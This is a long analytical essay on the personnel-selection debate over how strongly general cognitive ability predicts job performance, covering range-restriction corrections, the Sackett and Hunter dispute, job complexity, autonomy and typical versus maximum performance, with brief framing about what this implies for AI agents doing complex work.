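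*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes correcting for disagreement between supervisors as close to a consensus practice, though a minority of researchers opposes it. Two supervisors may disagree because they see different parts of the work, and the correction then treats real information as noise. The choice of reliability matters less than the choice of *U*. A reliability of .80, which the National Academy of Sciences committee preferred in 1989, raises the correlation from .28 to .31. The .70 that Salgado and Moscoso found in the Employment Service's reports raises it to .33, and .52, another common estimate, raises it to .39.

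### Where the ratio of 1.5 came from

Hunter had test scores for people in the studies but not for all the applicants to each job, so he pooled the workers from all the studies and used the spread of their scores as a stand-in for the spread among applicants. The average spread within one study was .67 of the spread in the pool, which makes the pool's spread about 1.5 times as large.

A pool of workers from many occupations resembles the national workforce, but an employer hiring a bookkeeper chooses among applicants for that job, who tend to differ less from one another. The committee raised this objection in the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), which contains the chapter on GATB validities. Sackett and Daniel Ostgaard later found that applicants for a given job had on average 10 percent less spread than the workforce. Reducing Hunter's ratio by 10 percent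 gives 1.35, which lowers the estimate from .50 to .46.

Hunter's ratio also implies a great deal of sorting into occupations by ability. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and .67 squared is .45, so only about 45 percent of the variance in ability would be among people in the same study. The other 55 percent would be between the occupations studied.

Richardson and Norgate argue in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (2015) that psychologists lack a clear theory of what goes on in the mind during an IQ test, and have therefore defended the tests by pointing to correlations with outcomes such as job performance. That defence is weaker if nearly half of the usual correlation of about .5 comes from corrections, and Richardson and Norgate urge caution in citing that figure.

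### Why Sackett and colleagues drop the last step

None of the employers in the GATB studies used GATB scores to hire. About 80 percent of the studies were *concurrent*, meaning they tested people who already held the job. In the others, the Employment Service tested applicants but did not give employers the scores. So the people hired could have a narrower spread of scores than applicants only if employers had chosen them by some other method that correlates with the test.

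How much narrower depends on that correlation and on how selective the employer is. If the spread among applicants is 1, then

spread of test scores among those hired = √(1 − *r*² × (1 − *s*²)),

where *r* is the correlation between the hiring method and the test, and *s* is the spread that remains on the hiring method itself. Suppose an employer interviews everyone and hires the best 30 percent. The spread of interview results falls to about .51. If interview results correlate with test scores at .50, the spread of test scores falls only to .90, and *U* is 1.11. With a test reliability of .80 the figure is .92, because the interview leaves the luck in the scores untouched. If the employer had instead hired the top half on the test itself, the spread would have fallen to .60.

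To reach Hunter's .67 with a perfectly reliable test, an employer who hires one applicant in twenty would need a hiring method that correlates with the test at .80. With a test reliability of .80, the same employer would need about .89. An employer who hires half of the applicants could not reach .67 at all with that test, even if the hiring method measured ability perfectly. (Sackett and colleagues quote .80 in one place and .90 in another, which fits these two cases.)

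Real hiring methods correlate with ability tests much less strongly. Sackett and colleagues collected correlations including .38 for unstructured interviews, .48 for job knowledge tests and .50 for *biodata* (scored questionnaires about a person's past), and found none above the .50 range. For Hunter's ratio to be right, nearly all the firms in the GATB programme would have had to hire using something very similar to another ability test and reject most applicants.

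European meta-analyses used large ratios for a different reason. The meta-analysis by Salgado and colleagues (2003) obtained an average ratio of 1.61 from 20 of its 120 studies and applied it to all 120, although 78 percent of them tested current employees. More than half of the 20 studies supplied only a hiring rate, which the researchers converted into a ratio as if the employer had hired on the ability test alone. Sackett and two colleagues used data from 174 American colleges to show how far off this conversion can be. The spread of SAT scores among applicants was on average 1.2 times the spread among enrolled students. The colleges made offers to 62 percent of applicants on average, which would have implied a ratio of 1.54 if the SAT had been the only basis for admission.

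### How they reach .31

Without a ratio they trusted, Sackett and colleagues corrected only for the unreliability of ratings. They combined four sets of studies:

| Studies | Observed validity | Criterion reliability | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older GATB studies (515) | .25 | .60 | .32 |
| Newer GATB studies (264) | .21 | .60 | .27 |
| European Community (93) | .29 | .52 | .40 |
| United Kingdom (12) | .22 | .60 | .28 |

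The average correlation, weighted by sample size, is .31. The European and British meta-analyses had reported .62 and .48 after correcting for range restriction.

The correlation falls from .51 to .31 for three reasons. Dropping the correction for range restriction lowers it by .15. Sackett and colleagues also used the older GATB studies of all jobs, while Schmidt and Hunter used those of medium-complexity jobs, and this lowers it by another .04. Adding the other three sets of studies lowers it by the remaining .01.

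They also calculated how wrong the .31 could be. With the lower reliability of .52, a hiring method that correlates with the test at .50, and an employer who hires one applicant in twenty, the estimate rises to .36, which they consider the highest plausible value. With a more typical mix of employers, correcting for range restriction would add about .01.

Estimates for many other hiring methods also fell, and the average of the top five dropped from .49 to .37. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers follow a scoring rule, now have the highest estimate, .42. General cognitive ability is tied for fifth with tests of honesty and dependability.

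### The replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute each premise. They argue that a hiring method could plausibly correlate with the test at .90, and they cite several studies in which employers hired 30 percent of applicants or fewer. They also think Sackett and colleagues underestimated how much selective hiring lowers the observed correlation, because Sackett and colleagues used the indirect correction that Hunter, Schmidt and Le introduced in 2006.

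That formula is exact only if the hiring method relates to performance solely through the ability that the test measures. An interview that also picks up diligence breaks this condition. Low scorers who got through the interview then tend to be diligent, so they perform almost as well as the high scorers, and the correlation among employees falls further than the narrower spread of scores would suggest. The formula may still be better than the older, direct formula. *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Le and Schmidt, 2006) found in simulations that it gave more accurate averages.

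*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) argues against requiring the applicants' actual spread of scores before correcting a concurrent study. Such a study includes only current employees, so it can never supply that number, and the requirement would rule out correction in nearly every case. Oh and colleagues would instead take the spread of the national workforce and reduce it by a suitable amount, such as the 10 percent that Sackett and Ostgaard found. They also doubt that concurrent studies suffer less from range restriction than *predictive* ones, which test people first and measure their performance later. They cite a 1984 meta-analysis by Neal Schmitt and others, in which the two designs gave roughly equal observed validities.

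Sackett, Berry and colleagues respond in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023) that the quoted sentence goes on to separate out predictive studies in which the employer had hired on the test. For cognitive tests, the observed validity was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the test played no part in hiring, and .26 where it did. Sackett and colleagues would expect this order, though it doesn't prove that the concurrent studies were free of range restriction. They add that a test correlates highly with a hiring decision whenever it is part of that decision. If an employer averages three measures that correlate at .25 with one another, each measure correlates at .71 with the average.

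Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select for ability even without a test, because they look for people who can plan, reason and solve problems. Schooling and interviews both reflect ability, and people drift toward jobs whose complexity suits them. As a result, the workers in any occupation are more alike in ability than the applicants, and much more alike than the population. Kulikowski also objects that comparing a corrected figure for medium-complexity jobs with an uncorrected figure for all jobs is comparing "apples and oranges". The objection is fair, but the mix of jobs accounts for only .04 of the .20 difference.

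Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, doubt that people sort themselves in this way, since most people estimate their own ability poorly. Only 4 percent of the GATB studies covered jobs that required a degree, so schooling can't have done much of the sorting either. They conclude that nobody has a solid explanation for Hunter's .67, which partly supports Sackett's suspicion of it. But they defend Hunter's use of the workforce's spread, because a counsellor advising an unemployed person on which occupation to enter needs to compare that person with the whole workforce.

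The correlation between ability and job performance depends on whom one compares. If people sort themselves by ability before they apply, an employer's applicants vary less in ability than the workforce as a whole. A test will then help that employer less than it helps a career counsellor advising people who haven't yet sorted themselves, and both figures can be correct. Correcting to the workforce's spread of ability comes closer to measuring how much ability matters for doing the work, while correcting to the applicants' spread measures how much a test improves hiring.

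New data narrowed the range of possible ratios of worker to applicant spread. Sackett and colleagues applied Hunter's pooling method to the raw data of the newer GATB studies, took 10 percent off the resulting estimate of applicant spread, and found that applicants had only 6 percent more spread than workers. They also quote an average ratio of .77 from Salgado and Moscoso, who went back to the original reports. The 10 percent adjustment raises that ratio to .86, and raises the .73 for the job performance studies alone to .81.

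Sackett and colleagues did not calculate what .86 would do to Hunter's estimate. The indirect correction, with a test reliability of .80, works like this:

1. Luck makes up 20 percent of the variance in applicants' scores and does not shrink, so the spread of ability itself is √((.86² − .20) / .80) = .82 of its size among applicants.
2. The test's reliability among workers is 1 − .20 / .86² = .73. Dividing .36 by √.73 gives .42, the correlation between ability and performance among workers.
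3. Applying the direct formula to .42, with *U* equal to 1 / .82 = 1.22, gives .49 among applicants.
4. Multiplying by √.80 gives .44, the correlation with an applicant's test score.

The next table repeats the calculation for each ratio in the dispute. All the figures begin with the .36 for medium-complexity jobs.

| Workers' spread as a share of applicants' | Origin of the ratio | Direct formula | Indirect formula |
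|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No correction | .36 | .36 |
| .94 | Newer GATB studies | .38 | .39 |
| .86 | Older studies, as Sackett and colleagues quote them | .41 | .44 |
| .81 | Older studies of job performance only | .43 | .48 |
| .67 | Hunter | .50 | .63 |

Hunter's ratio gives by far the highest values. But the ratios from the older studies suggest a correction of .05 to .12, more than the "minimal" effect that Sackett and colleagues expected when they left out the correction. They left it out to keep their estimates conservative, and they accept that this causes a small underestimate. For the older GATB data, the underestimate may be larger.

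### Studies from this century

The GATB studies are between 40 and 75 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett et al., 2023) covers studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average observed validity was .16, which rose to .22 after corrections for unreliable ratings and, in the predictive studies, for range restriction. Correcting only for unreliable ratings, with a reliability of .60, gives .16/√.60 = .21, so the correction for range restriction probably contributed very little.

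The estimate varies across settings, with a standard deviation of .11 after allowing for sampling error. If validities follow a bell curve, the middle 80 percent run from about .08 to .36. Some employers would find the test almost useless, while for others its validity would be close to the revised average for the older studies.

Critics suspected that the sample of studies was biased. By 2000 most researchers considered the value of ability tests settled, and new studies often included one only as a baseline for a new predictor, which might favour samples where ability predicted performance poorly. In their reply to the commentaries, Sackett and colleagues report a preliminary check. The validity of ability did not differ between studies in which a new measure improved on the ability test, studies in which it didn't, and studies that didn't test this. Unpublished studies from consultants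 also gave results similar to the published ones.

Cucina and Hayes find it paradoxical that the estimated validity of ability fell from .51 to .31 and then to the low .20s. Work has become more complex, so validity should have risen if ability matters more in complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues answer that jobs also now demand more teamwork and dealing with people. If supervisors now give those things more weight, and ability predicts them poorly, ability will predict less of the overall rating even if it matters as much as ever for technical work.

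Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, offer another explanation. They used 649 validity coefficients from four periods, taken from studies of the GATB and the Wonderlic, a short commercial ability test. They also found that Wonderlic scores among applicants to particular occupations had become more alike over time, which they attribute to rising education. Employers demand degrees, partly because modern work requires them and partly as a rough substitute for testing ability, so people with similar schooling, and therefore similar scores, apply for the same jobs. In about 75 percent of cases, the correction for range restriction is now minimal.

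Steel and Fariborzi's estimates of how much of the variance in job performance intelligence explains range from 42.3 percent down to 2.6 percent, which they call a 16-fold difference. The corresponding correlations are .65 and .16, which differ by a factor of about four. The higher figure is a corrected historical estimate, and the lower one is contemporary.

Education cannot plausibly explain the whole fall from .65 to .16 just by making applicants more alike in ability. By the range restriction formula, the spread of ability among applicants would have to shrink to about a fifth of its earlier size. Something else must explain part of the fall, such as a change in what supervisors reward or old estimates that were too high. Still, if schooling now does some of the sorting that tests once did, a low validity among applicants is weaker evidence that ability matters little for the work.

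### What both sides accept

Neither side defends using the workforce's spread of test scores in every case. Oh and colleagues would reduce it first, and Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) argue in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that researchers should correct whenever they have the necessary information about applicants. The two sides disagree about what to do without that information. Schoen (2023), a commentator, goes further in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* and calls the use of corrected validities in hiring "a dubious practice". Sackett and colleagues reply that employers want to know how a test works among applicants, so researchers need to adjust a correlation measured among people already hired.

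They also agree that supervisors' ratings capture only part of performance. Cucina and Hayes report higher validities for predicting performance on hands-on tests and in training, and Sackett and colleagues say their conclusions apply only to overall ratings. Kulikowski and Sackett both recommend that employers combine ability tests with other measures rather than abandon them.

The averages are a poor guide to any single workplace, as Sackett and colleagues say. They would use the averages to decide which tests are worth trying. An employer with enough staff could then check how well the chosen test predicts performance in its own jobs.

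## Does the link with job complexity survive the criticism?

The argument about AI agents depends less on the average correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance than on how much that correlation rises with job complexity. If ability predicted performance equally well in every job, the psychological evidence would be no reason to expect a more capable model's lead to widen on harder tasks. Multiplying every correlation by the same number can't create a difference between jobs, but it can make a small one look large. In Hunter's figures, the observed validities were .30 for synthesising information and .20 for copying. Correction raised them to .58 and .40, which widened the gap from .10 to .18. The uncorrected values are therefore the better place to start.

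### Older and newer studies compared

The US Employment Service ran 264 more GATB studies in the 1970s and 1980s, with about as many people in total as Hunter's 515 studies. *GATB Validities* gives the observed validities of cognitive ability in both sets, and the table shows those for job performance.

| Job family | Complexity | Older studies | Newer studies | Workers in newer studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
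| Synthesising and coordinating information | High | .30 | .25 | 630 |
| Setting up machines, precision work | High | .31 | .15 | 3,900 |
| Analysing, compiling, computing | Medium | .27 | .21 | 19,206 |
| Copying and comparing | Low | .20 | .18 | 10,862 |
| Feeding machines and unloading them | Low | .14 | .19 | 200 |

Validity rises fairly steadily with job complexity in the older studies, but not in the newer ones. If the job families are merged into Hunter's three levels, weighted by the number of workers, the older studies give validities of .30, .27 and .20 for high, medium and low complexity. The newer studies give .16, .21 and .18, so in those studies ability predicted performance worst in the most complex jobs.

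That reversal comes mostly from a change in which workers were studied. People who set up machines made up 32 percent of the high-complexity workers in the older studies and 86 percent in the newer ones. With the older proportions, the newer figure for high complexity would be .22 instead of .16. The figures would then be .22 for high complexity, .21 for medium and .18 for low, so they would still rise with complexity, but the gap between high and low would be .04, down from .11.

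The low figure for setting up machines may also have little to do with ability. In that job family, validity fell from .32 to .13 for the spatial and perceptual tests and from .20 to .07 for the dexterity tests. Three quite different kinds of test all lost at least half their validity, so a shared cause such as poor ratings or untypical workplaces seems more likely than a change in how much thinking the work takes. But the National Academy of Sciences committee found no such cause, so this remains a guess.

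Synthesising information still has the highest validity in the newer studies, but with only 630 workers the true value could be anywhere from about .18 to .32. Among 45 dated older studies of this family, later ones tended to find lower validities for cognitive ability (a correlation of −.37 with the year, after allowing for the type of criterion and study design), so validity may already have been declining. The committee thought that only the two largest families had enough studies for this kind of analysis, and in those it found no trend between 1945 and 1979.

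The two largest families offer the best comparison. The average validity is higher for analysing jobs than for copying jobs, by .07 in the older studies and by .03 in the newer ones, which include 30,000 workers across the two families. Sampling error is unlikely to explain even the smaller gap. But validities also vary among jobs in the same family. After removing sampling error, the committee estimated that they have a standard deviation of about .06 within each of these families, twice the gap in the newer studies. If someone picked one job at random from each family, ability would predict performance better in the analysing job only about 64 percent of the time.

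The gap doesn't come from differences between men and women, even though many of the copying studies included only women and many of the analysing studies only men. Across the older and newer studies combined, the validities for analysing and copying are .24 and .21 in the all-male studies and .23 and .20 in the all-female ones.

### Composite scores and the content of the work

One table in the committee's report seems to show no difference in validity between complex and simple jobs. It appears in *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, the chapter on whether the GATB works equally well for different groups, and reproduces results that David Synk and David Swarthout compiled from 113 studies run since 1972. Among nonminority workers, the average validity was .19 for analysing jobs and .20 for the simpler copying jobs. Among Black workers, it was lower for both, at .15 for analysing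 jobs and .12 for copying jobs.

These validities are for composites rather than cognitive ability alone. Synk and Swarthout used a mix of the battery's scores suited to each job family, so equal figures show that a suitable mix of tests predicted performance about equally well in both kinds of job. The committee's own calculations for the newer studies agree. With the best weights and a correction for unreliable ratings, the composite correlated with performance at .24 in analysing jobs and .25 in copying jobs. Cognitive ability was slightly more useful in the analysing jobs, and dexterity was slightly more useful in the copying jobs (observed validities of .12 and .16).

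Results for composites also vary by a few hundredths between sets of studies. Swarthout, Synk and William Goode compared men and women in studies from the same period and found that the composite predicted somewhat better in analysing jobs than in copying jobs (.24 against .20 for men, .25 against .22 for women).

If the useful mix of tests changes from one job family to the next, the content of the work may matter as well as its complexity. The cognitive score consists largely of vocabulary and arithmetic, and the more complex jobs in the GATB studies often involve words and numbers. EHS Today's *Testing for Specific Abilities Might be Better Predictor of Job Performance*, a trade-press report, describes a study of 81 adults by Phillip Ackerman and Anna Cianciolo, who suggested that matching a test's content to the task may improve prediction more than the task's complexity does. A laboratory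 study of that size can't settle the question for real jobs, and Schmidt and Hunter's evidence that tailored sets of aptitudes predict no better than general ability counts against the suggestion. But the GATB data can't separate the two explanations, because no study held the content of the work constant while varying its complexity.

### What the corrections do to the slope

Corrections can also change the slope if they differ between simple and complex jobs. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zhou and others (2022), which found that the reliability of overall performance measures averages .46 for managerial jobs and .61 for other jobs. Supervisors probably find it harder to agree about a manager than about a machine operator, because a manager's results take longer to appear and depend on many other people. If the observed validity is the same for both groups of jobs,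 correcting for unreliability should make it 15 percent higher for managers than for the others (√(.61/.46) = 1.15).

In the newer GATB studies, the observed validities are .25 for jobs that involve synthesising information and .18 for jobs that involve copying. Correcting both for a rating reliability of .61 raises them to .32 and .23. If supervisors' ratings in the synthesising jobs are only as reliable as ratings of managers, the corrected validity for those jobs is .37 instead of .32, and the gap between the two job families is .14, twice the observed gap.

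Sackett and colleagues did make this change for assessment centres, which employers use mostly for managers and in which trained observers score candidates on simulated work tasks. The lower reliability raised the estimated validity of assessment centres from .29 to .33. For cognitive ability, Sackett and colleagues used a single reliability, .60 or .52, across all jobs in a set of studies. That makes little difference to average validity, but it probably hides part of the rise in validity with job complexity. How much it hides is uncertain, because some people, such as engineers, may do very complex work without managing anyone, and Zhou's figures don't show how well supervisors agree about engineers.

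Correcting for range restriction could also steepen the slope if complex jobs select people more strictly than simple ones, leaving their workers more alike. This was the case in the older GATB studies, and the difference in range restriction accounts for nearly all of the gap that Salgado and Moscoso found between high- and medium-complexity jobs.

But applicants for complex jobs also have more similar test scores. Salgado and Moscoso's *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* cites Sackett and Ostgaard's finding that the spread of applicants' scores was 3 percent below the national norm for the least complex jobs and about 10 percent below it for the rest. Employers want to know how well a test predicts performance among applicants, so the correction should be reduced more for complex jobs.

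In the older studies, the validities are .39 for high-complexity jobs and .25 for low-complexity jobs after correction for unreliable ratings, using a reliability of .60. Suppose the workers at both levels have 73 percent of the workforce's spread in test scores, the average Salgado and Moscoso found in the job performance studies. Correcting to the whole workforce with the direct formula gives .50 and .34, so the gap grows from .14 to .17. Correcting to the applicants for each kind of job gives .46 and .33, and the gap is .14 again. On these assumptions, correcting for range restriction raises both validities but barely changes the gap between them. The gap would be wider if the figure were less than 73 percent for complex jobs, as Salgado and Moscoso's data suggest.

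In the newer studies, Sackett and colleagues estimate that scores varied only 6 percent more among applicants than among workers, which gives little reason for a large correction at any level of complexity. The committee pooled the workers in each job family from both sets of studies. Four of the five families had similar standard deviations, from 48.4 to 49.7 points, with the highest among people who synthesise information. People who set up machines had the lowest, at 45.6. If complex work drew on a much narrower part of the population, scores should have varied less among people who synthesise information than in most other families.

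### Why validity could fall while jobs became more complex

Cucina and Hayes raise the paradox that validity has fallen while work has grown more complex. This challenges the claim that validity rises with job complexity, as well as the lower estimates of validity. The fall from .51 to .31 comes mainly from dropping a correction, but the fall from .31 to about .22 still needs explaining. In observed validities, this is a fall from roughly .24 in the older GATB studies of job performance to .16 in this century's studies.

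Validity rises too little with job complexity for a shift toward complex jobs to raise the average much. In the older studies, 12 percent of the workers had high-complexity jobs, 41 percent medium and 47 percent low. If those shares had changed to 40, 45 and 15 percent, the average observed validity would have risen from .24 to .27. If every worker had moved into a high-complexity job, it would have reached only .30. A fall of .08 from some other cause would more than cancel that gain of .06, so validity could rise with complexity even though the average fell. Cucina and Hayes's objection still applies to anyone who can't say what the other cause was.

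Sackett and colleagues' explanation, that supervisors now give more weight to teamwork, could be enough to account for the fall in validity from .31 to .22. Suppose ability correlates at .40 with technical performance and .10 with teamwork, and the two correlate at .50 with each other. If supervisors rate only technical performance, validity is .40. If they weight both equally, it falls to .29, which is about the same proportional drop. Complex jobs may involve more teamwork than simple ones, in which case the change would also make validity rise less with job complexity.

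Steel and Fariborzi argue that rising education has made applicants more alike. This could also make validity rise less steeply with job complexity. Employers demand degrees mainly for complex jobs, so validity among applicants should have fallen most in those jobs, even if ability matters as much as ever for doing the work.

Neither explanation fits the earlier drop well. Validities had already fallen in the GATB studies of the 1970s and 1980s, when supervisors typically filled in a standard rating form. The committee ruled out most of the obvious causes. Job performance was the criterion in 83 percent of both the older and the newer studies. The drop appeared within job families, so a different mix of jobs couldn't explain it, and range restriction was slightly milder in the newer studies. Some researchers had argued that the Employment Service pooled workers from many employers to include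 enough minority workers, and that the employers' different standards would make the ratings less consistent. But when the committee calculated validities separately for each employer with at least ten workers, the average hardly changed. The committee also doubted that jobs in general had changed, because the military's test battery showed no similar decline, and it concluded that the drop "remains a mystery".

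This century's average validity of .22 also does not show whether validity still rises with job complexity. Validity varies across settings with a standard deviation of .11, which is large enough to allow this. If a third of the studies fell at each of three levels of complexity, and complexity explained all of that variation, validity would be about .27 higher for high-complexity jobs than for low-complexity ones. Jobs and workplaces differ in many other ways, so the real gap must be smaller, and it could be zero.

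### How far up the scale the evidence reaches

The evidence that ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs is strongest in the lower half of the complexity scale. Ability predicted performance somewhat better in analysing jobs than in copying jobs in both the older and the newer studies, and among men and women separately. The observed difference is small (.03 to .07), but it recurs too often to be an accident of one sample. Salgado and colleagues' European studies, which didn't use the Employment Service's data, found a trend in the same direction.

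The increase in validity from medium to high complexity is much less certain. The observed difference was .03 in Hunter's studies and .01 in Salgado and Moscoso's larger collection. In the newer GATB studies it was −.05, or +.01 with the older mix of jobs. Corrected differences are much larger, up to .17 (.78 versus .61) in the pooled figures from eight meta-analyses, but those figures depend on the large corrections for range restriction that Sackett and colleagues reject. Ratings are less reliable in complex jobs, which is a good reason to think the true difference is larger than the observed one, and possibly substantial.

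Hardly any of the GATB evidence concerns professional work. Cucina and Hayes found that most of the jobs were entry-level, and only 4 percent of the studies covered jobs that required a degree. Companies now give AI agents software projects and research tasks that would otherwise go to people with degrees, so the analogy with human workers depends on test validity continuing to rise with job complexity in the range where psychologists have the least data.

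## What else decides performance, and does autonomy change the answer?

Companies want AI agents for work that nobody supervises closely. Studies of human workers would be a better guide to such work if they showed that ability tests predict performance well in autonomous jobs, not only in complex ones. Hunter's complexity levels can't show this because they are based on job codes that don't measure how much workers decide for themselves. Other psychologists have studied autonomy, but mostly to learn how it changes the influence of personality on performance.

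### How autonomy differs from complexity

Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, used ratings of occupations from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's successor to the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Judges, chief executives and hairdressers are among those with the most freedom to make decisions at work, while tyre builders and ticket agents have little.

O*NET also rates independence, the degree to which workers guide themselves with little or no supervision and rely on themselves to get things done. Taxi drivers have a lot of it and waiters have little. Across occupations, independence is nearly unrelated to freedom, with a correlation of −.10. A chief executive decides a great deal but gets things done through other people, while a taxi driver works alone on a narrow task. Calling a job autonomous can therefore refer to either freedom or independence.

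Freedom in a job overlaps more with complexity than with independence. Judge and Zapata averaged the ratings for freedom, variety and lack of structure into one score for how loosely an occupation prescribes the way people work. This score correlates at .63 with how much innovation the occupation requires. If a test predicts performance better in loosely prescribed jobs, that may be because those jobs are also more complex.

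### Personality counts for more when workers are free

Barrick and Mount (1993), in *Autonomy as a Moderator of the Relationships Between the Big Five Personality*, compared the personality scores of 146 managers with their supervisors' ratings. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be dependable, organised and hard-working, correlated with performance at .25, and extraversion at .14. Both correlations were higher among managers with more autonomy. Agreeableness also mattered more for those managers, but the more agreeable ones got lower ratings.

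The study compared managers only with other managers, so differences in job complexity probably explain less of the result than they would in a comparison of judges with ticket agents. But the sample was so small that, if the managers were split into two equal groups by autonomy, the correlations in the two groups would have to differ by about .33 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The study is therefore better evidence that autonomy matters than of how large its effect is.

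Judge and Zapata tested the idea on many more studies, starting from the theory of *situation strength*. According to this theory, personality affects performance more in weak situations, where people follow their own inclinations, than in strong ones, where clear rules and close control make most people behave alike. Judge and Zapata used eight features of each occupation to predict how strongly personality correlated with performance in studies of that occupation.

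All of the Big Five personality traits predicted performance better in loosely prescribed jobs. The regression weights ranged from .20 for openness to .42 for agreeableness, with .30 for conscientiousness. Conscientiousness also predicted performance better in jobs with more independence (.23), but high stakes, such as serious consequences of an error, made almost no difference to its validity (.02). The eight job features together explained only 20 percent of the variation between studies in the validity of conscientiousness. Judge and Zapata expected conscientiousness to matter more in jobs that demand attention to detail, but it mattered less.

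Personality doesn't always have more influence in jobs with more autonomy. *Moderators of the personality-performance relationship* found that in jobs with little autonomy, emotionally stable people helped beyond their formal duties more than others did, while in jobs with a lot of autonomy people did so regardless of personality.

### Does autonomy change what ability predicts?

There is little direct evidence on whether autonomy changes how strongly ability predicts performance. *The Importance of Job Autonomy, Cognitive Ability, and Job-Related Skill* (Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and Hemingway, 2005) found that workers with more autonomy or more ability tended to define their jobs more broadly, and that those who did so performed better. But the study treated autonomy and ability as separate influences, so it doesn't show whether one strengthens the effect of the other. *Predicting Job Satisfaction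 through individual Cognitive Ability and Job Autonomy* (Dopeso-Fernández, Giusti and Kucel, 2019) found that the two interact, but it studied job satisfaction rather than performance.

Theory doesn't give a clear answer either. Fewer instructions leave workers more to figure out, which should make ability more important in Gottfredson's account. They also give an able but careless person more room to do poor work.

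A calculation with invented numbers shows how these effects could offset each other. Suppose that in a closely supervised job, one standard deviation of ability adds .30 standard deviations of performance and one standard deviation of conscientiousness adds .15. Ability and conscientiousness are unrelated, and other influences make up the rest, so the validity of ability is .30. In a freer job, suppose conscientiousness adds .45 on the same scale and everything else is unchanged. The validity of ability falls to .28 because performance now varies more for reasons unrelated to ability. If freedom also raises ability's contribution to .45, its validity rises to .40.

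So the evidence on personality doesn't tell us whether ability predicts performance better or worse in jobs with more autonomy. To find out, researchers would have to compare jobs of equal complexity that differ in autonomy.

### What people can do and what they usually do

*Maximum performance* is what people achieve over a short period when they know someone is assessing them and they try their hardest. *Typical performance* is how they work from day to day. Ability tests measure maximum performance, while unsupervised work depends mostly on typical performance.

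The meta-analysis *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (Beus and Whitman, 2012) estimated that typical and maximum performance correlate at only .42, and found that ability relates more strongly to maximum than to typical performance.

The best-known military evidence comes from Project A, a US Army research programme from the 1980s. Its researchers reduced about 270 measures of each soldier to five kinds of performance: core technical proficiency, general soldiering proficiency, effort and leadership, personal discipline, and physical fitness and bearing. Cucina and Hayes set the Project A results beside a comparison they calculated from data John Hunter published in 1983. *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Nye, Ma and Wee, 2022) provides a third comparison, from 201 samples collected since 1990.

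| Data | Measure of performance | Correlation with ability | Corrected for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | Core technical proficiency | .63 | Range restriction |
| Project A | General soldiering proficiency | .65 | Range restriction |
| Project A | Ratings factor | .15 | Range restriction |
| Hunter | Hands-on tests | .49 | Unreliable criterion |
| Hunter | Supervisors' ratings | .27 | Unreliable criterion |
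| Nye and colleagues | Objective task performance | .37 | Both |
| Nye and colleagues | Rated task performance | .23 | Both |

Ability predicts ratings worst in all three sets of data, but the gap between .63 and .15 in Project A exaggerates the difference. The ratings factor is a *method factor*, which captures what the ratings share because researchers collected them in the same way, rather than how well supervisors thought a soldier did the job. The technical measures also include written tests of what soldiers knew, which favour a written aptitude test. The National Research Council reports that aptitude scores predicted job knowledge tests better than hands-on tests in all 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs that had both.

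Hands-on tests alone give lower correlations. Across 23 military jobs, the median correlation between hands-on performance and scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) was .26, or .38 after correction for range restriction. The difference in skill is still considerable. On average, people in the group with the highest AFQT scores did slightly better on hands-on tests in their first year of service than people in the lowest-scoring group did after more than three years.

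How well ability predicts performance also depends on which tasks are tested and how they are weighted. In the Marine Corps test for riflemen, an aptitude score correlated at .51 with land navigation, .13 with live rifle fire and .02 with the use of hand grenades. Military experts gave live fire a quarter of the weight in the total score. If they had given more weight to navigation, the aptitude score would have predicted the total better.

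Supervisors' ratings seem to measure something quite different from hands-on tests. In nine Army jobs, correlations with hands-on scores were only .18 to .28 for ratings of job performance, compared with .35 to .57 for written tests of job knowledge. The National Research Council thinks the ratings probably miss technical skill and also pick up effort and discipline that hands-on tests leave out.

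Sackett and colleagues object that hands-on tests measure maximum performance, so high validities for them don't show how well ability predicts ordinary work. Cucina and Hayes reply that participants often know their results are only for research and may not try their hardest. They add that personality predicted core technical proficiency at .26 and the ratings factor at only .18, which would be odd if the technical measures captured only skill. But they also say the technical measures included ratings by supervisors and peers, which weakens this second point.

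Nye and colleagues' figures support Cucina and Hayes more strongly. Nye's objective measures include sales volume and customer complaints, which build up over months of ordinary work, and ability predicted these measures better than it predicted ratings. If that is right, ratings are part of the problem. But the model adds the same .14 for objective measurement to every kind of performance, so the .37 is not a separate estimate for task performance. In the Employment Service's data, however, Salgado and Moscoso found that ability predicted production records less well than it predicted ratings, so it remains uncertain how well ability predicts everyday output.

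### Interviews, knowledge and narrower abilities

Structured interviews lead the revised rankings at .42, and job knowledge tests reach .40, compared with .31 for cognitive ability in the older studies and about .23 in studies from this century. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, notes that Schmidt and Hunter judged other methods by what they added to an ability test. Since interviews now rank first, an employer might instead start with an interview and judge other methods by what they add to it.

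Cucina and Hayes warn that an employer who replaces ability tests with job knowledge tests is still selecting for ability, because the two correlate at about .50. Many applicants for a first job also have no job knowledge to test. In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, job knowledge explained less than half of ability's validity. In the revised figures, it could explain most of that validity. If ability predicted performance only through job knowledge, its validity would be .50 × .40 = .20, which is close to the .23 from recent studies, though further below the older .31.

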